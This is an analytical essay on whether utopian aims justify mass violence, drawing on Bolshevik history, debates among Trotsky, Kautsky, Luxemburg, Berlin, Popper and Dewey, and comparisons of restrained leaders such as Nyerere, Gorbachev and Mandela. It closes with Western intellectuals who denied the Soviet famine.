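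For a long time Bolsheviks rarely killed other Bolsheviks. In 1932 Martemian Riutin circulated a fierce attack on Stalin within the party. According to Werth's notes to Bukharin's letter, Stalin reportedly wanted him executed, but other Politburo members objected to a penalty the party had never applied to a Communist leader. Riutin went to prison instead. His membership protected him because enough powerful people still insisted on the rule against executing party leaders. The police shot him in January 1937, after the first show trial had broken that rule.

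The protection that party members had enjoyed never extended to anyone outside the party. The historian Sergo Mikoyan, whose father Anastas was one of Stalin's closest associates, calls the early party an enclave of freedom in a totalitarian state. In *Stalinism as I Saw It* (1992), he recalls that the Bolsheviks showed little indignation when courts tried economists and engineers as members of parties that did not exist. When the police arrested the Bolsheviks themselves, no independent court or newspaper was left to defend them.

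Belief in the party also made its accusations harder to resist. Yuri Piatakov, a senior industrial official, had boasted that Bolsheviks could turn violence against themselves and drop a cherished idea within 24 hours if the party required it. Someone who thought this way had no firm basis for telling the party that it was wrong about him. Piatakov confessed at his trial in January 1937, and the police shot him soon afterwards.

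The accused also could not prove their loyalty by professing it. In *Extract from J.V. Stalin's presentation (Dec. 1936 CC Plenum)*, Stalin complained that Bukharin kept talking about his sincerity and demanding trust. Stalin said the party had trusted Kamenev and Zinoviev when they renounced their mistakes, but he now regarded them as proven traitors.

Robert Eikhe, a Bolshevik since 1905, led the party in Western Siberia in 1937, and his post gave him a seat on one of the first three-member panels. Mironov, the local police chief, testified that Eikhe had pushed to arrest party members without evidence. The police arrested Eikhe in April 1938 and tortured him until he signed a confession they had written. In February 1940, two days before he was shot, he told the court that he was innocent and would die believing in the truth of party policy, as he had believed in it all his life.

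## How can a good aim remove the limits on harm?

Bukharin wrote from prison that it would be petty to set his own life against interests of world importance. A ruler who hopes to end poverty and exploitation for good can reason in the same way about other people's lives:

1. The goal is immensely valuable, because everyone who lives after we reach it will benefit.
2. Only this policy will get us there.
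3. The people who resist the policy stand between humanity and the goal.
4. So almost any cost is worth paying to overcome them.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a lecture that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. If someone really believes that mankind can be made just and happy forever, he asked, "what could be too high a price to pay for that?" He attributed this belief to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, and perhaps Pol Pot. A person can find the argument convincing without being cruel, and it seems to permit more harm the more they care about future generations.

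### Can anyone know what the ideal society is?

Berlin thought the goal itself made no sense. Some good things can't exist together in full. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak without a decent life, and rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy. If he was right, a society that combines every good thing is impossible even in theory, and nobody should die for it. He added that every solution creates new problems nobody can predict, so no plan can be final.

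This is a good answer to someone who promises perfection, but a ruler can make the same argument for a more modest goal. A country where nobody starves is possible, and it would be worth a great deal even if liberty and equality still clashed there. Berlin accepted that coercion for short-term goals may be justified when people are desperate enough. But he condemned mass killing for distant goals, and quoted Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who called an infinitely remote end a trap. People are certain to die for such a goal, while the reward keeps moving further away. Berlin compared the victims to eggs broken for an omelette, and warned that "the habit of breaking them grows" as the killing continues.

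Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, that science can't settle which final goal is best. A planner who wants a single ideal society will therefore meet people with other ideals whom he can't win over by argument. Building the new society also takes decades, during which people may change their minds about what they want. If they do, the earlier sacrifices may have been for nothing, so the planner has a reason to suppress criticism and even the memory of rival ideals. This argument explains the Bolsheviks' treatment of other socialists better than their treatment of peasants, whose grain the state took mainly for the towns and for export.

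Popper advised fighting concrete evils such as disease and poverty by direct means, for example by building hospitals or guaranteeing a minimum income. He thought people could agree on these evils much more easily than on an ideal. But Lenin and Mao could have replied that hunger and exploitation were concrete evils too, so the more useful part of his advice is about direct means. People can soon see whether a hospital is helping them, while it was much harder for a peasant to judge whether giving up his grain now would one day make his grandchildren rich.

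### Was terror necessary?

Karl Kautsky, the best-known Marxist theorist in Germany, wanted the socialist revolution to succeed. In *Terrorism & Communism* (1919), he accepted that the Bolsheviks' motives were "certainly of the best". He thought they went wrong when they gave up democracy to bring socialism immediately to a backward country, and that from then on they could not avoid terror. He believed that if most people reject socialism, its time has not yet come.

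Kautsky also argued that a good end can't justify a means that works against it. In his view, the Bolsheviks had given up most of their aims to keep power. By 1919, he wrote, they had placed a new class of officials over the workers and rebuilt the bureaucracy and conscript army they had promised to destroy.

Trotsky published *Terrorism and Communism* in 1920, while he was running the Red Army. In it he blamed the bloodshed on foreign intervention, arguing that the Russian revolution would have been the most bloodless imaginable if workers had already taken power in Germany, France and England. He held that a class that had won power had to keep it by whatever methods worked, and he called the choice between imprisoning enemies and shooting them a question of "expediency". He preferred shooting because a prison sentence would not frighten people who expected the government to fall. In a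 passage quoted by The Spectator (1921), he said that anyone who rejects terror in principle must also reject the rule of the working class, and so "digs the grave of Socialism".

Trotsky had one very effective reply to Kautsky, who had conceded that the Bolsheviks had done a great service to the workers of all countries by surviving for two years. Trotsky answered that they had survived by the sword. But this shows at most that the party needed terror to stay in power. To justify the terror by the goal, he also had to show that keeping this party in power, by these methods, would lead to a society without exploitation. He largely took that for granted, because he thought that the working class was bound to win and that terror could only hasten the end of a class already doomed.

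Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary who wrote about the Bolsheviks in *The Russian Revolution* from a German prison in 1918, rejected both men's positions. She thought that following Kautsky's advice to wait would betray the revolution, and she accepted force against property and against officials who sabotaged the new government. But she denied that the party had a "ready-made formula" for socialism. She argued that a government can abolish the old system by decree, but people have to discover by experience how to build the new one, and they can correct mistakes only if they are free to point them out. "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently," she wrote. She thought that without elections and a free press, a dozen leaders would end up ruling alone.

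Luxemburg's argument opposes the claim that terror was necessary, because if she was right, terror destroyed something that socialism needed. She was lenient towards the Bolsheviks, who faced war and German occupation. She thought the real danger came when they made "a virtue of necessity" and recommended their emergency methods to everyone. Savran argues in *Rosa Luxemburg and the Russian Revolution* that she changed her mind on the main issues during the German revolution that began that November. Even if she did, her point about correcting mistakes fits the later famines very well.

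### Trotsky and Dewey

By 1938 Trotsky was in exile in Mexico, and some of his critics on the left had reminded him of his part in crushing the Kronstadt revolt. He replied in *Their Morals and Ours* that only the end can justify the means, but that the end needs justifying too. He considered an end justified if it increased humanity's power over nature and abolished the power of some people over others. Anything was permissible, he wrote, "which really leads to the liberation of mankind".

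Trotsky said this rule forbade deceiving the masses, staging false trials and trying to make people happy without their participation, because such methods could never set workers free. He used it to condemn Stalin. But the rule did not forbid killing, and Trotsky declined to say in advance which acts it allowed. He said "the living experience of the movement", guided by theory, would provide the answer.

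The American philosopher John Dewey, who had chaired the commission that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges, agreed with Trotsky in *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938) that only consequences can justify an action. But he pointed out that "end" can mean the result someone hopes for or the result that follows. A sincere hope justifies nothing by itself, so a person who uses violence to liberate people has to keep checking whether it does. Dewey thought Trotsky had skipped this step by deducing class struggle from a supposed law of history, because if a law guarantees that the method is right, nobody needs to examine its results.

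Dewey seems right about this. Trotsky's standard was reasonable, but he had already decided what it would show. According to Novack (1965), one of his followers, other work kept Trotsky from writing the reply he wanted to write. Victor Serge, who had also served the Bolsheviks and opposed Stalin, was more willing to examine the results. In his *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, written in 1940, he admitted that the germs of Stalinism were present even in the party's heroic early years.

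### Who stands in the way?

Trotsky defended terror by asking whether one may kill a murderer who raises his knife over a child, and whether slaves may kill their jailers to escape. Most people would say yes, but in both examples the person killed is attacking or imprisoning someone and can't be stopped any other way. The examples therefore justify fighting the White armies but not shooting hostages, who are already prisoners.

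Trotsky went from justifying the killing of a murderer to justifying the killing of hostages by widening the idea of an enemy. Writing about the Paris Commune of 1871, a workers' government that the French army crushed, he treated nearly everyone in the city who sympathised with the army's side as a spy ready to shoot the Communards in the back. He also wrote that a revolution, like a war, "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands". If the purpose of an execution is to frighten other people, it hardly matters whether the victim was dangerous. Kautsky printed a Cheka announcement of March 1919 that it would hold arrested members of two rival socialist parties as hostages, and that their fate would depend on how their parties behaved.

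People who really do obstruct a plan may also be right about it. A peasant who hides grain because he expects the collective farm to fail is obstructing the plan, but he is also giving the planners evidence that it may not work. Stalin and Mao lost that evidence because they so often punished people for reporting bad news. Trotsky acknowledged that the Communists' truth was not absolute, but said they could not debate the point with armed opponents. That was reasonable on a battlefield, but it was a poor reason to close the newspapers of unarmed people.

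### Working out the price

Suppose a plan would, if it succeeded, give 600 million people an extra 25 years of life each, or 15 billion life-years. Carrying it out would kill 10 million people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, at a cost of 400 million life-years. If life-years are all that matter, the plan is worth trying when

chance of success × 15 billion > 400 million

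The chance therefore has to be above about 2.7 per cent. A committed revolutionary would put it much higher, so the decision would look easy to him.

| Value of success (life-years) | Chance of success | Expected gain (life-years) | Gain minus the cost of 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 2.7% | 405 million | +5 million |
| 15 billion | 1% | 150 million | −250 million |
| 150 billion | 1% | 1.5 billion | +1.1 billion |

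If the chance of success is a more realistic 1 per cent, the plan fails by its own standard, and the planner should give it up even if his moral beliefs haven't changed. But he can always rescue a doubtful plan by counting benefits further into the future. If he expects them to last for ten generations instead of one, the utopia is worth ten times as much, the chance he needs falls to about 0.27 per cent, and the plan passes again.

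This calculation leaves out what would happen without the killing. Suppose the violent plan has a 5 per cent chance of success and peaceful reform has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the same goal. Violence then adds only two percentage points, worth 300 million life-years, which is too little to justify the killing even though 5 per cent is well above the threshold. A utopia ten times larger would still justify it, because the two points would then be worth 3 billion. But if peaceful reform is at least as likely to succeed, no utopia is large enough to justify the killing. If reform is more likely to succeed, a larger utopia makes violence even worse, because more is lost by choosing the less likely route. Kautsky and Luxemburg both thought that terror made socialism less likely, so their objection holds however good the goal is.

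### Better estimates or fixed limits?

A follower of Dewey can say the planner's only mistake was his estimate. Better estimates would probably have prevented most of the famine deaths, and a planner who relies on them can still act drastically when the evidence strongly supports it.

Nobody can estimate such small chances. The Soviet, Chinese and Cambodian projects all failed to create the society they promised. Three failures in a row would happen 97 per cent of the time if each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, and 91 per cent of the time if each had a 3 per cent chance, so we can barely use the record to distinguish a plan that fails the test from one that passes. Ruling out a 0.27 per cent chance with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,100 failures. Knowing why the projects failed helps more than counting the failures, but a believer can say that he has learned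 from those mistakes.

Popper wrote that the misery of one generation is never a mere means to the happiness of later ones, and that neither more happiness nor more generations would improve the argument. He also thought we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken literally, this rule would forbid building a motorway, where a predictable number of people will die so that others can travel faster. A planner could also claim to be preventing future misery, such as famine, and Popper's wording doesn't clearly exclude that justification.

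The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different defense of limits in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that evolution may have shaped people to believe sincerely that they should overthrow corrupt rulers for everyone's good, and then to enjoy power as the old rulers did. They don't plan this, so they can't detect it by examining their motives. If he is right, someone who concludes that he must seize power or kill for the common good should treat that conclusion as a sign that his reasoning has gone wrong. The evolutionary story is speculative, but the advice depends only on the weaker claim that people often misjudge when harming others is for the best. Stalin's habit of identifying himself with the cause is an example of this misjudgment.

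A rule against such acts can itself have good consequences, so this defence appeals to people who judge everything by results. Suppose that of every 50 leaders who decide to kill 10 million people for a utopia worth 15 billion life-years, one is right. A rule that stopped all 50 would save 19.6 billion life-years by preventing 49 useless slaughters, and would forgo a net gain of 14.6 billion, so it is worth having. But if the utopia is worth 150 billion, the rule forgoes far more than it saves. Anyone who keeps the limit only because it gives the better total can therefore lose it in the same way as before. To avoid this, he has to refuse to reconsider the limit when the stakes seem high, or think that killing innocent people is wrong for some reason other than the total.

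### Moral conviction in surveys and experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people who see an issue as moral care less about how they get their way. Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how far their view on an issue, such as abortion, reflects their core moral beliefs. In four studies published in 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions wanted more social distance from those who disagreed with them and chose to sit farther away from them. Groups with mixed opinions showed less good will and had more difficulty agreeing on a procedure for settling a disagreement when it was a moral one. These effects remained after the researchers allowed for how extreme, important and certain people's opinions were.

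An experiment by Skitka and David Houston (2001) bears more directly on whether ends justify means. Participants read about a murder defendant who was either lawfully executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial. When they knew he was guilty, they judged the two deaths about equally fair. The trial affected their judgments mainly when his guilt was uncertain. A secret policeman who is sure that kulaks are enemies may similarly see little reason for a trial.

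In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further, arguing that most people who commit violence feel that it is right or even a duty, because it punishes a wrong or restores a proper relationship. Their examples range from honour killings to torture and war, but they didn't sample violent acts at random, so the book can't establish what share of violence has such motives. In five later studies, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that describing strangers in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not to harm them for behaving immorally, which suggests that people can want to punish someone they still see as fully human.

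This research supports the idea that moral certainty weakens people's concern for fair procedure, but it can't show how often such certainty leads to killing. The participants mostly answered questions or imagined what they would do, and none had police under their command. Skitka's surveys also measured convictions that people already had, so something else about those people may explain part of the difference. Moral conviction can also protect people. In a 2012 study by Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka, participants who opposed torture on moral grounds were better at resisting a majority that favoured it. Believing firmly that some acts are forbidden may be one of the few things that can counter devotion to a cause.

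### The victims of doing nothing

Revolutionaries answer calls for limits with the serious argument that refusing radical change leaves existing injustice in place. People were dying of hunger and overwork in Russia and China before any revolution, and counting only the deaths caused by action leaves them out. Trotsky called the sacredness of human life a "shameful lie" in a society that buys and sells human labour. He wrote, "To make the individual sacred we must destroy the social order which crucifies him."

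He pointed to the American Civil War, in which the North arrested suspected sympathisers of the slave-owners without the usual legal protections, and mobs wrecked the presses of newspapers that supported the South. The war killed at least 600,000 soldiers and freed about four million people from slavery. Someone who thinks the North was right to fight must accept that a good aim sometimes justifies large-scale violence.

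But the example also counts against Trotsky. The North fought armies, and the abuses he describes were far milder than the Cheka's shootings. The North also freed the slaves without trying to exterminate the slave-owners as a class. A limit on killing prisoners and unarmed people would still have allowed radical change. The North could have won the war under it, and the Bolsheviks could have fought the Whites and redistributed land.

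Even a narrow limit on harm may sometimes lead to more deaths. So may a wider commitment to persuasion and elections, which in India meant slower progress against hunger and disease. Berlin accepted that no one can avoid this kind of moral risk. He thought extreme measures might occasionally be necessary, but that anyone who took them had to remember that they might be mistaken. He believed the best a government could usually do was to keep its people from reaching a point where every choice is intolerable.

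## Which idealists held great power without mass killing?

Lenin, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot are notorious because so many people died under them. A list of such rulers can show how idealism contributed to killing, but it can't show how often idealists with power kill. The same four names would make up 80% of the idealists who ever held that much power if there had been five, but only 4% if there had been a hundred. To find out whether idealism makes rulers more dangerous, we would also need the rate of mass killing among equally powerful rulers without such ideals.

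Adding Nelson Mandela to the list because he was merciful would still be choosing cases by their outcome. It would be fairer to set the conditions first and then look at every ruler who met them. Each ruler should have had a sincere programme to remake society, real means of coercion, and serious resistance or failure to deal with, because a ruler whose plans go smoothly has little reason to kill.

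Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Jawaharlal Nehru of India, Mikhail Gorbachev of the Soviet Union and Nelson Mandela of South Africa meet these conditions to very different degrees. They are well known for their restraint, so we can't use them to estimate how common restraint is. They are more useful for testing explanations of why some idealists kill and others don't.

### Nyerere's villages

Nyerere led Tanganyika to independence from Britain in 1961 and was president of Tanzania, formed by Tanganyika's union with Zanzibar, until 1985. He wanted scattered farming families to live together in villages, share land and work, and have schools, clinics and clean water. He called this *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) quotes his view that "people can only develop themselves", which ruled out forcing anyone to join.

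According to The Conversation's *The legacy of autocratic rule in Tanzania*, only 15 per cent of the population chose to resettle between 1969 and 1973, and the ruling party then ordered people to live in villages. One villager remembered that "the soldiers came, they came to worry the people" and destroyed their belongings or loaded them onto trucks. Others had better memories. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) describes officials burning down homes and whole villages. It cites the political scientist James C. Scott's estimate that the state forcibly moved at least five million people, and other estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the rural population ended up in the new villages.

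Nyerere therefore broke his own rule on a huge scale. He also ran a one-party state that could detain opponents without trial. In 1969 his party shut down the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of villages that had chosen to farm communally and wanted to run their own affairs.

But the coercion did not become mass killing. On Christmas Day 1971 a farmer shot dead Wilbert Klerruu, a regional commissioner who was pressing people to farm communally. The state tried the farmer for murder and hanged him, but it did not take hostages or go after others of his class, as the Bolsheviks did after Uritsky's murder in 1918. Later in the decade the home affairs minister, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, resigned because police had tortured suspects, some of whom died in custody. He succeeded Nyerere as president in 1985.

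Tanzania also avoided mass starvation, although severe drought in several regions caused a major food shortage between 1974 and 1976, at the height of the resettlement. Most families moved only a short distance, so many could still reach their old fields. The government imported grain and distributed relief, partly to draw people into the villages. Most importantly, Nyerere was not trying to build heavy industry rapidly and pay for it with peasants' grain. Tanzania's state grain buyers paid low prices, but they did not impose quotas like those that had starved Soviet and Chinese villages.

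Nyerere's villages affected politics long after he left office. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) compares people who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, in districts where officials had moved more or fewer families. Where resettlement had been more intense, those who had been schoolchildren then identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their ethnic group as adults. They also trusted the state more, demanded less accountability from it and were more willing to approve of one-party rule. The most likely cause is the political education in the new village schools. Nyerere was a fairly gentle ruler, but these attitudes can make people less likely to resist a harsher one.

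### Mengistu's resettlement

Ethiopia's military government, the Derg, partly modelled its planned villages on Tanzania's. Its leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, called himself a Marxist-Leninist, though it is hard to say how much of the doctrine he believed. He had killed on a large scale before he moved anyone into the villages. Tufts University's *Ethiopia* reports at least 1,000 deaths in a few days in Addis Ababa, the capital, around May Day 1977. At the time, neighbourhood committees had authority to kill suspects without giving a reason.

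Ethiopia's government ran two relocation programmes during the famine of the mid-1980s. Under villagisation, it gathered about 12 million people into planned villages, mostly near their old homes. Under resettlement, it sent people from the famine-stricken north to the distant south and south-west, and soldiers moved many of them by force. Country Studies' *Ethiopia* puts the number resettled at about 600,000 in 1985 and 1986, while Cultural Survival's *Resettlement and Villagization* gives about 800,000 by March 1986.

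Resettlement was much deadlier. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that the government expelled in December 1985, estimated that maltreatment and disease killed about 100,000 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Strategy to Foster Human Rights in Ethiopia*. If 800,000 people moved, that is one in eight. Other human rights groups spoke of tens of thousands of deaths. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was campaigning against Mengistu, but even the lower figures are far worse than anything in Tanzania.

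Mengistu ignored good advice on resettlement from his government's own relief commission. The commission had stopped an earlier scheme in 1983 because it was costly and the settlers still needed food aid. Human Rights Watch reports that the commission's review, completed in September 1984, recommended a small, slow programme that used oxen instead of tractors. Two months later the government began a large, fast one instead. It was fighting rebels in the north, and moving peasants out of rebel areas had an obvious military use. Human Rights Watch's *Evil Days* holds Mengistu's government directly responsible for the deaths of at least half a million civilians, mostly through the way it fought its wars and used hunger in them.

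Moving peasants into planned villages therefore did not by itself cause mass deaths, which also depended on distance, disease, war and indifference to warnings. But the comparison is an imperfect test of the two leaders' characters, because Nyerere faced no civil war at home.

### Nehru's plans and India's farmers

Nehru was prime minister from India's independence in 1947 until his death in 1964. He admired Soviet planning and wanted a socialist society, with state-owned heavy industry and five-year plans. Hunger was central to his politics. He called the Bengal famine of 1943 "the final judgment on British rule in India". *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* describes how ending hunger then became a nationalist duty.

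In January 1959, a few months after Mao's communes spread across China, Nehru's Congress party resolved that Indian farmers should pool their land in cooperatives. Landowning farmers objected, including many in Congress, and opponents founded a new party that year. Nehru promised not to coerce anyone, and the plan was barely carried out.

Nehru would have found it very hard to force farmers into cooperatives. State governments controlled farming, courts heard challenges to land reform, and his Congress party needed the votes of the farmers who objected. He had a large army and police force, but he could not have used them against farmers for long and stayed in office. We can therefore infer little from his patience over the cooperatives about what he would have done with Mao's powers.

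Mass killing also took place under Nehru's government, though not to carry out the plan. In September 1948 the Indian army took over the princely state of Hyderabad. An inquiry Nehru commissioned estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died during and after the invasion, many of them Muslims massacred by local Hindus, in some places with soldiers' help. Nehru seems to have been appalled, but his government kept the report secret.

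### Famine in China, ordinary deaths in India

Dreze and Sen (1989) point out in *Hunger and Public Action* that India has had no large-scale famine since independence, despite several alarming falls in food supply. British officials had drawn up Famine Codes in the late nineteenth century, under which a threatened district hired people on public works, usually for cash, and gave direct help to those who could not work. The codes worked only if a government chose to use them. In 1943, during a famine that killed about three million people, the governor of Bengal told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because doing so would have obliged him to provide relief.

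After India's independence, newspapers and opposition politicians made that kind of evasion much harder. The main case study in *Famine Prevention in India* is the drought in the state of Maharashtra from 1970 to 1973, when relief works employed nearly five million people at their peak. China had a good system for distributing food too, but no opposition or free press to force its leaders to admit there was a famine.

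Dreze and Sen then turn to deaths in normal years, where India comes off much worse. In 1986 India's death rate was 12 per thousand people and China's was 7. India had 781 million people, so the difference was

781 million × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 3.9 million extra deaths a year

Their highest estimate of deaths in the Chinese famine is 29.5 million. India's higher death rate caused 3.9 million extra deaths a year, which add up to more than that every eight years. Current estimates of the famine's death toll range from 15 to 45 million, which India's extra deaths would match in about four to twelve years.

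This calculation is rough. A country's death rate depends partly on how many infants and old people it has, and the 1986 gap can't be projected back over Nehru's years, since life expectancy in China and India was about the same in the early 1950s. But by about 1980 life expectancy, which does not depend on the age mix, was also much higher in China, at least 65 years compared with about 52 in India.

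Grain output per person in China barely grew, from 301 kilograms a year in the mid-1950s to 305 two decades later, so larger harvests do not explain why people lived longer under the communes. Dreze and Sen credit clinics, public health campaigns, food rationing and "barefoot doctors", villagers with basic medical training. China under Mao had more than twice as many doctors per person as India and spread them more evenly. After the market reforms of 1979, farm output doubled in seven years, but the death rate stopped falling and may have risen as rural health insurance and medical services shrank. The communes had helped to pay for those services, so the utopian project deserves some of the credit for the lives the services saved.

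A free press did little about ordinary hunger in India, because newspapers report famines but rarely report a child's death from diarrhoea. Anyone who says restraint is always safer therefore has to count the people who die when a government does too little. India's record is strong evidence against restraint if restraint means leaving poverty alone.

The comparison between India and China is much weaker evidence against restraint in the use of force. The Indian state of Kerala achieved health results comparable to China's through public programmes under elected governments. Sri Lanka, another democracy, cut its death rate from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand in the 1940s alone, and by the mid-1980s its people lived about as long as the Chinese. China could have trained barefoot doctors without purging Peng Dehuai. India fell short mainly because it committed too little to basic health care and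 schooling, and it could have provided more of both without giving up elections.

Elections do not fully explain India's freedom from famine either. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, notes that public action, markets and food aid together now usually limit deaths where crop failure is the main threat. India had all three, including large shipments of American wheat in the 1960s. Tanzania had no opposition party or free national press but still imported food in time.

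### Gorbachev's refusal to hold the empire by force

Gorbachev had greater means of coercion than Stalin. When he became Soviet leader in March 1985, he inherited several million soldiers, the KGB (the successor to Stalin's secret police) and nuclear weapons. He was also a sincere socialist who thought more openness and some competition would restore what Lenin had intended. Both his grandfathers had been arrested under Stalin. In 1988 he told the United Nations that every country had the right to choose its own system.

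Communist rule collapsed across eastern Europe the following year. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks, although earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Gorbachev's record inside the Soviet Union is less clear. In April 1989 soldiers in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, attacked demonstrators with gas and sharpened spades, and about 20 people died. Georgian party leaders had asked for troops, and Gorbachev denied having approved the attack. In January 1990, a week after mobs in Baku had murdered Armenians, he signed the decree imposing a state of emergency there. The army killed more than 130 people as it moved in. In January 1991 he sent Lithuania an ultimatum to restore the Soviet constitution, and three days later troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius. Fourteen civilians died, and he again denied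 having given the order.

Fewer than 200 people died in the three crackdowns. After each one, hardliners urged Gorbachev to order more force, and he could have, but he usually went back to negotiating. His record looks far worse with Afghanistan included. Soviet troops stayed there for nearly four years under him, and their bombing and reprisals killed many thousands of civilians before he withdrew them in February 1989.

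Gorbachev had practical as well as moral reasons for restraint. He wanted Western loans and arms agreements, and by 1991 he could not be sure that the army would obey him. But the practical reasons were weaker in 1989, and he doesn't seem to have seriously considered using the army then, even though a few divisions might have kept East Germany communist for years.

### Mandela's compromises

Mandela helped found the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC) in 1961 and spent 27 years in prison. The ANC's programme was to end white rule, redistribute land and bring the mines and banks into public ownership. Mandela began talking to the government from prison in the mid-1980s, before his colleagues had agreed to it.

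Political violence killed about 14,000 people in South Africa between Nelson Mandela's release from prison in 1990 and the first free election in 1994. When a white extremist shot the popular ANC leader Chris Hani in April 1993, Mandela appealed for calm on television and pointed out that a white woman had helped the police catch the killer. He gave up nationalisation and accepted a coalition with the party that had imprisoned him. In 1995 the new Constitutional Court struck down proclamations he had issued on local government, and he publicly accepted the ruling. He left office in 1999 after one term.

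Mandela may have had more opportunity for revenge than any of the others, but he never had unchecked power. His opponents controlled the army until 1994, and afterwards he governed under a constitution he had helped negotiate. He is a good example of an idealist who accepted limits on his power, but his record is little evidence of what idealists do without them.

### Why these leaders stopped short

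| Leader | Could anyone lawfully remove him? | Class enemies in his doctrine | Response to failure or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyerere | Hardly; he was the only candidate | No | Forced people to move; imported grain |
| Nehru | Yes, parliament and voters | Landlords, but only their estates were at risk | Dropped cooperative farming |
| Gorbachev | Yes, at first his party's leaders | Inherited the idea and set it aside | Negotiated after each crackdown |
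| Mandela | Yes, parliament and voters | No | Gave up nationalisation |
| Mengistu | No | Yes | Expanded resettlement against advice |

Institutions that could remove the leader explain much of why Nehru and Mandela avoided mass killing, but not why Nyerere did, since hardly anyone could have removed him. The people best placed to remove Gorbachev wanted him to use more force, and some of them tried to overthrow him in August 1991. The power to remove a leader therefore makes people safer only if those who hold it are less willing to kill than he is.

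Limited state capacity explains less than one might expect. Nyerere's state was poor, and Carlitz and colleagues note that local officials varied widely in their conviction when enforcing resettlement. But Ethiopia was poor too, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people with a weaker administration than Nyerere's. Gorbachev could have killed far more people than any of them. Capacity limits the scale of killing, but even a weak state can kill a great many unarmed people.

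The lack of a class enemy fits all five cases well. Nyerere rejected class struggle outright and saw socialism as an extension of the family. He considered a farmer who would not move stubborn or ignorant, not a traitor. His officials might burn the farmer's house, but their doctrine did not call for killing him. The ANC's Freedom Charter of 1955 declared that South Africa belonged to all who lived in it, black and white. But leaders who dislike killing may choose gentler doctrines, in which case the doctrine is partly a sign of their character.

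Character is hard to test as an explanation for restraint because we mostly judge character from that same restraint. Earlier conduct is better evidence. Mengistu's killings in 1977 would have been a good reason to keep him away from any plan to resettle peasants. But nobody could have predicted Mandela's later patience from the sabotage campaign he had once organised.

The other four were also more willing than Mengistu to stop, although Nyerere stopped late and only in part. He pressed on with the villages long after it was clear that people did not want them. But he let communal farming fade, and in 1977 he publicly admitted that Tanzania was neither socialist nor self-reliant. Mao also admitted failure, at Lushan, but he punished the man who agreed with him. Stopping early enough is almost the same as not killing many people, so this explanation is partly true by definition. It is still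 useful to outsiders, because they can usually see how a leader first responds to bad news well before most of the deaths.

### Two cases of nearly unchecked power

Only Nyerere and Gorbachev held power at all close to Mao's, and both comparisons are loose. If three-quarters of idealists with unchecked power committed mass killing, there would be a one in sixteen chance that two picked at random would both refrain. If half did, the chance would be one in four. Two peaceful cases couldn't rule out a very high risk even if we had drawn them at random, and this section includes these two because they refrained.

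These cases show that a sincere plan to remake society need not end in slaughter, even when its author has an army and meets resistance. But much depended on the leader himself. Tanzanians could not have voted to stop Nyerere if he had decided, as Mao did in 1959, that his critics were enemies.

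## Why did educated outsiders praise these regimes?

Fear and ambition largely explain why officials served Stalin and Mao, but not why writers in London, Paris and Stockholm praised the same governments. These outsiders held no office in the countries they admired, and no secret police could arrest them at home. They could read uncensored newspapers and change their minds at little risk. Many were able and humane people. If they still denied or excused mass death, devotion to a cause can distort judgement even in people who neither hold power nor live in fear of it.

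The comparison isn't perfect. Outsiders also had less reason to be careful, because they would not go hungry if they were wrong about collective farms.

### Praise for the Soviet Union during the famine

The playwright George Bernard Shaw visited Moscow in July 1931. According to DBNL's *Bezoek Shaw aan Moskou*, he said on leaving that he was returning from the land of hope to the West's lands of despair. In March 1933, with the famine near its peak, he and twenty others signed a letter to the Manchester Guardian that called reports of slavery and starvation among Russian workers offensive and ridiculous.

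Sidney and Beatrice Webb had studied poverty in Britain for decades and helped to found the London School of Economics. They toured the Soviet Union in 1932, and Sidney returned in 1934. In *Soviet Communism*, Webb and Webb (1936) concluded that there had been no famine. They accepted that some harvests had failed and that people might have starved in small areas, but they blamed the shortages mostly on a "general strike of the peasantry". They dismissed estimates of three to ten million deaths as "unknown to any statistician". Modern estimates of the death toll range from 5 to 10.8 million.

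The Webbs had looked for evidence of famine by asking Soviet officials and foreign journalists. They also consulted a retired official who spoke Russian and had administered famine districts in India. He had visited some of the worst areas and found nothing that Indian officials would have called a famine. But he went in 1932, and deaths peaked early the next year, between the Webbs' own visits. The Webbs also cited an American traveller whose party had checked a rumour that starvation had killed all but one of the men in a village called Gavrilovka. The party found three deaths from typhus among 1,100 families. This was a sensible way to test the rumour, but one village is very weak evidence about a whole country.

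Better information might not have changed the Webbs' opinion of the government. They argued that feeding able-bodied peasants who had refused to work would encourage others to refuse. They admitted that deporting such families caused "much suffering to innocent victims", but concluded that the government "could hardly have acted otherwise". The American novelist Upton Sinclair was blunter. Reason's *The Pilgrim's Paradigm* quotes him as writing that the Soviet transformation might have killed a million people, or might yet kill five million, but that no great social change had ever come without killing. This was much the same argument as Trotsky's, although Sinclair had no army or office to protect.

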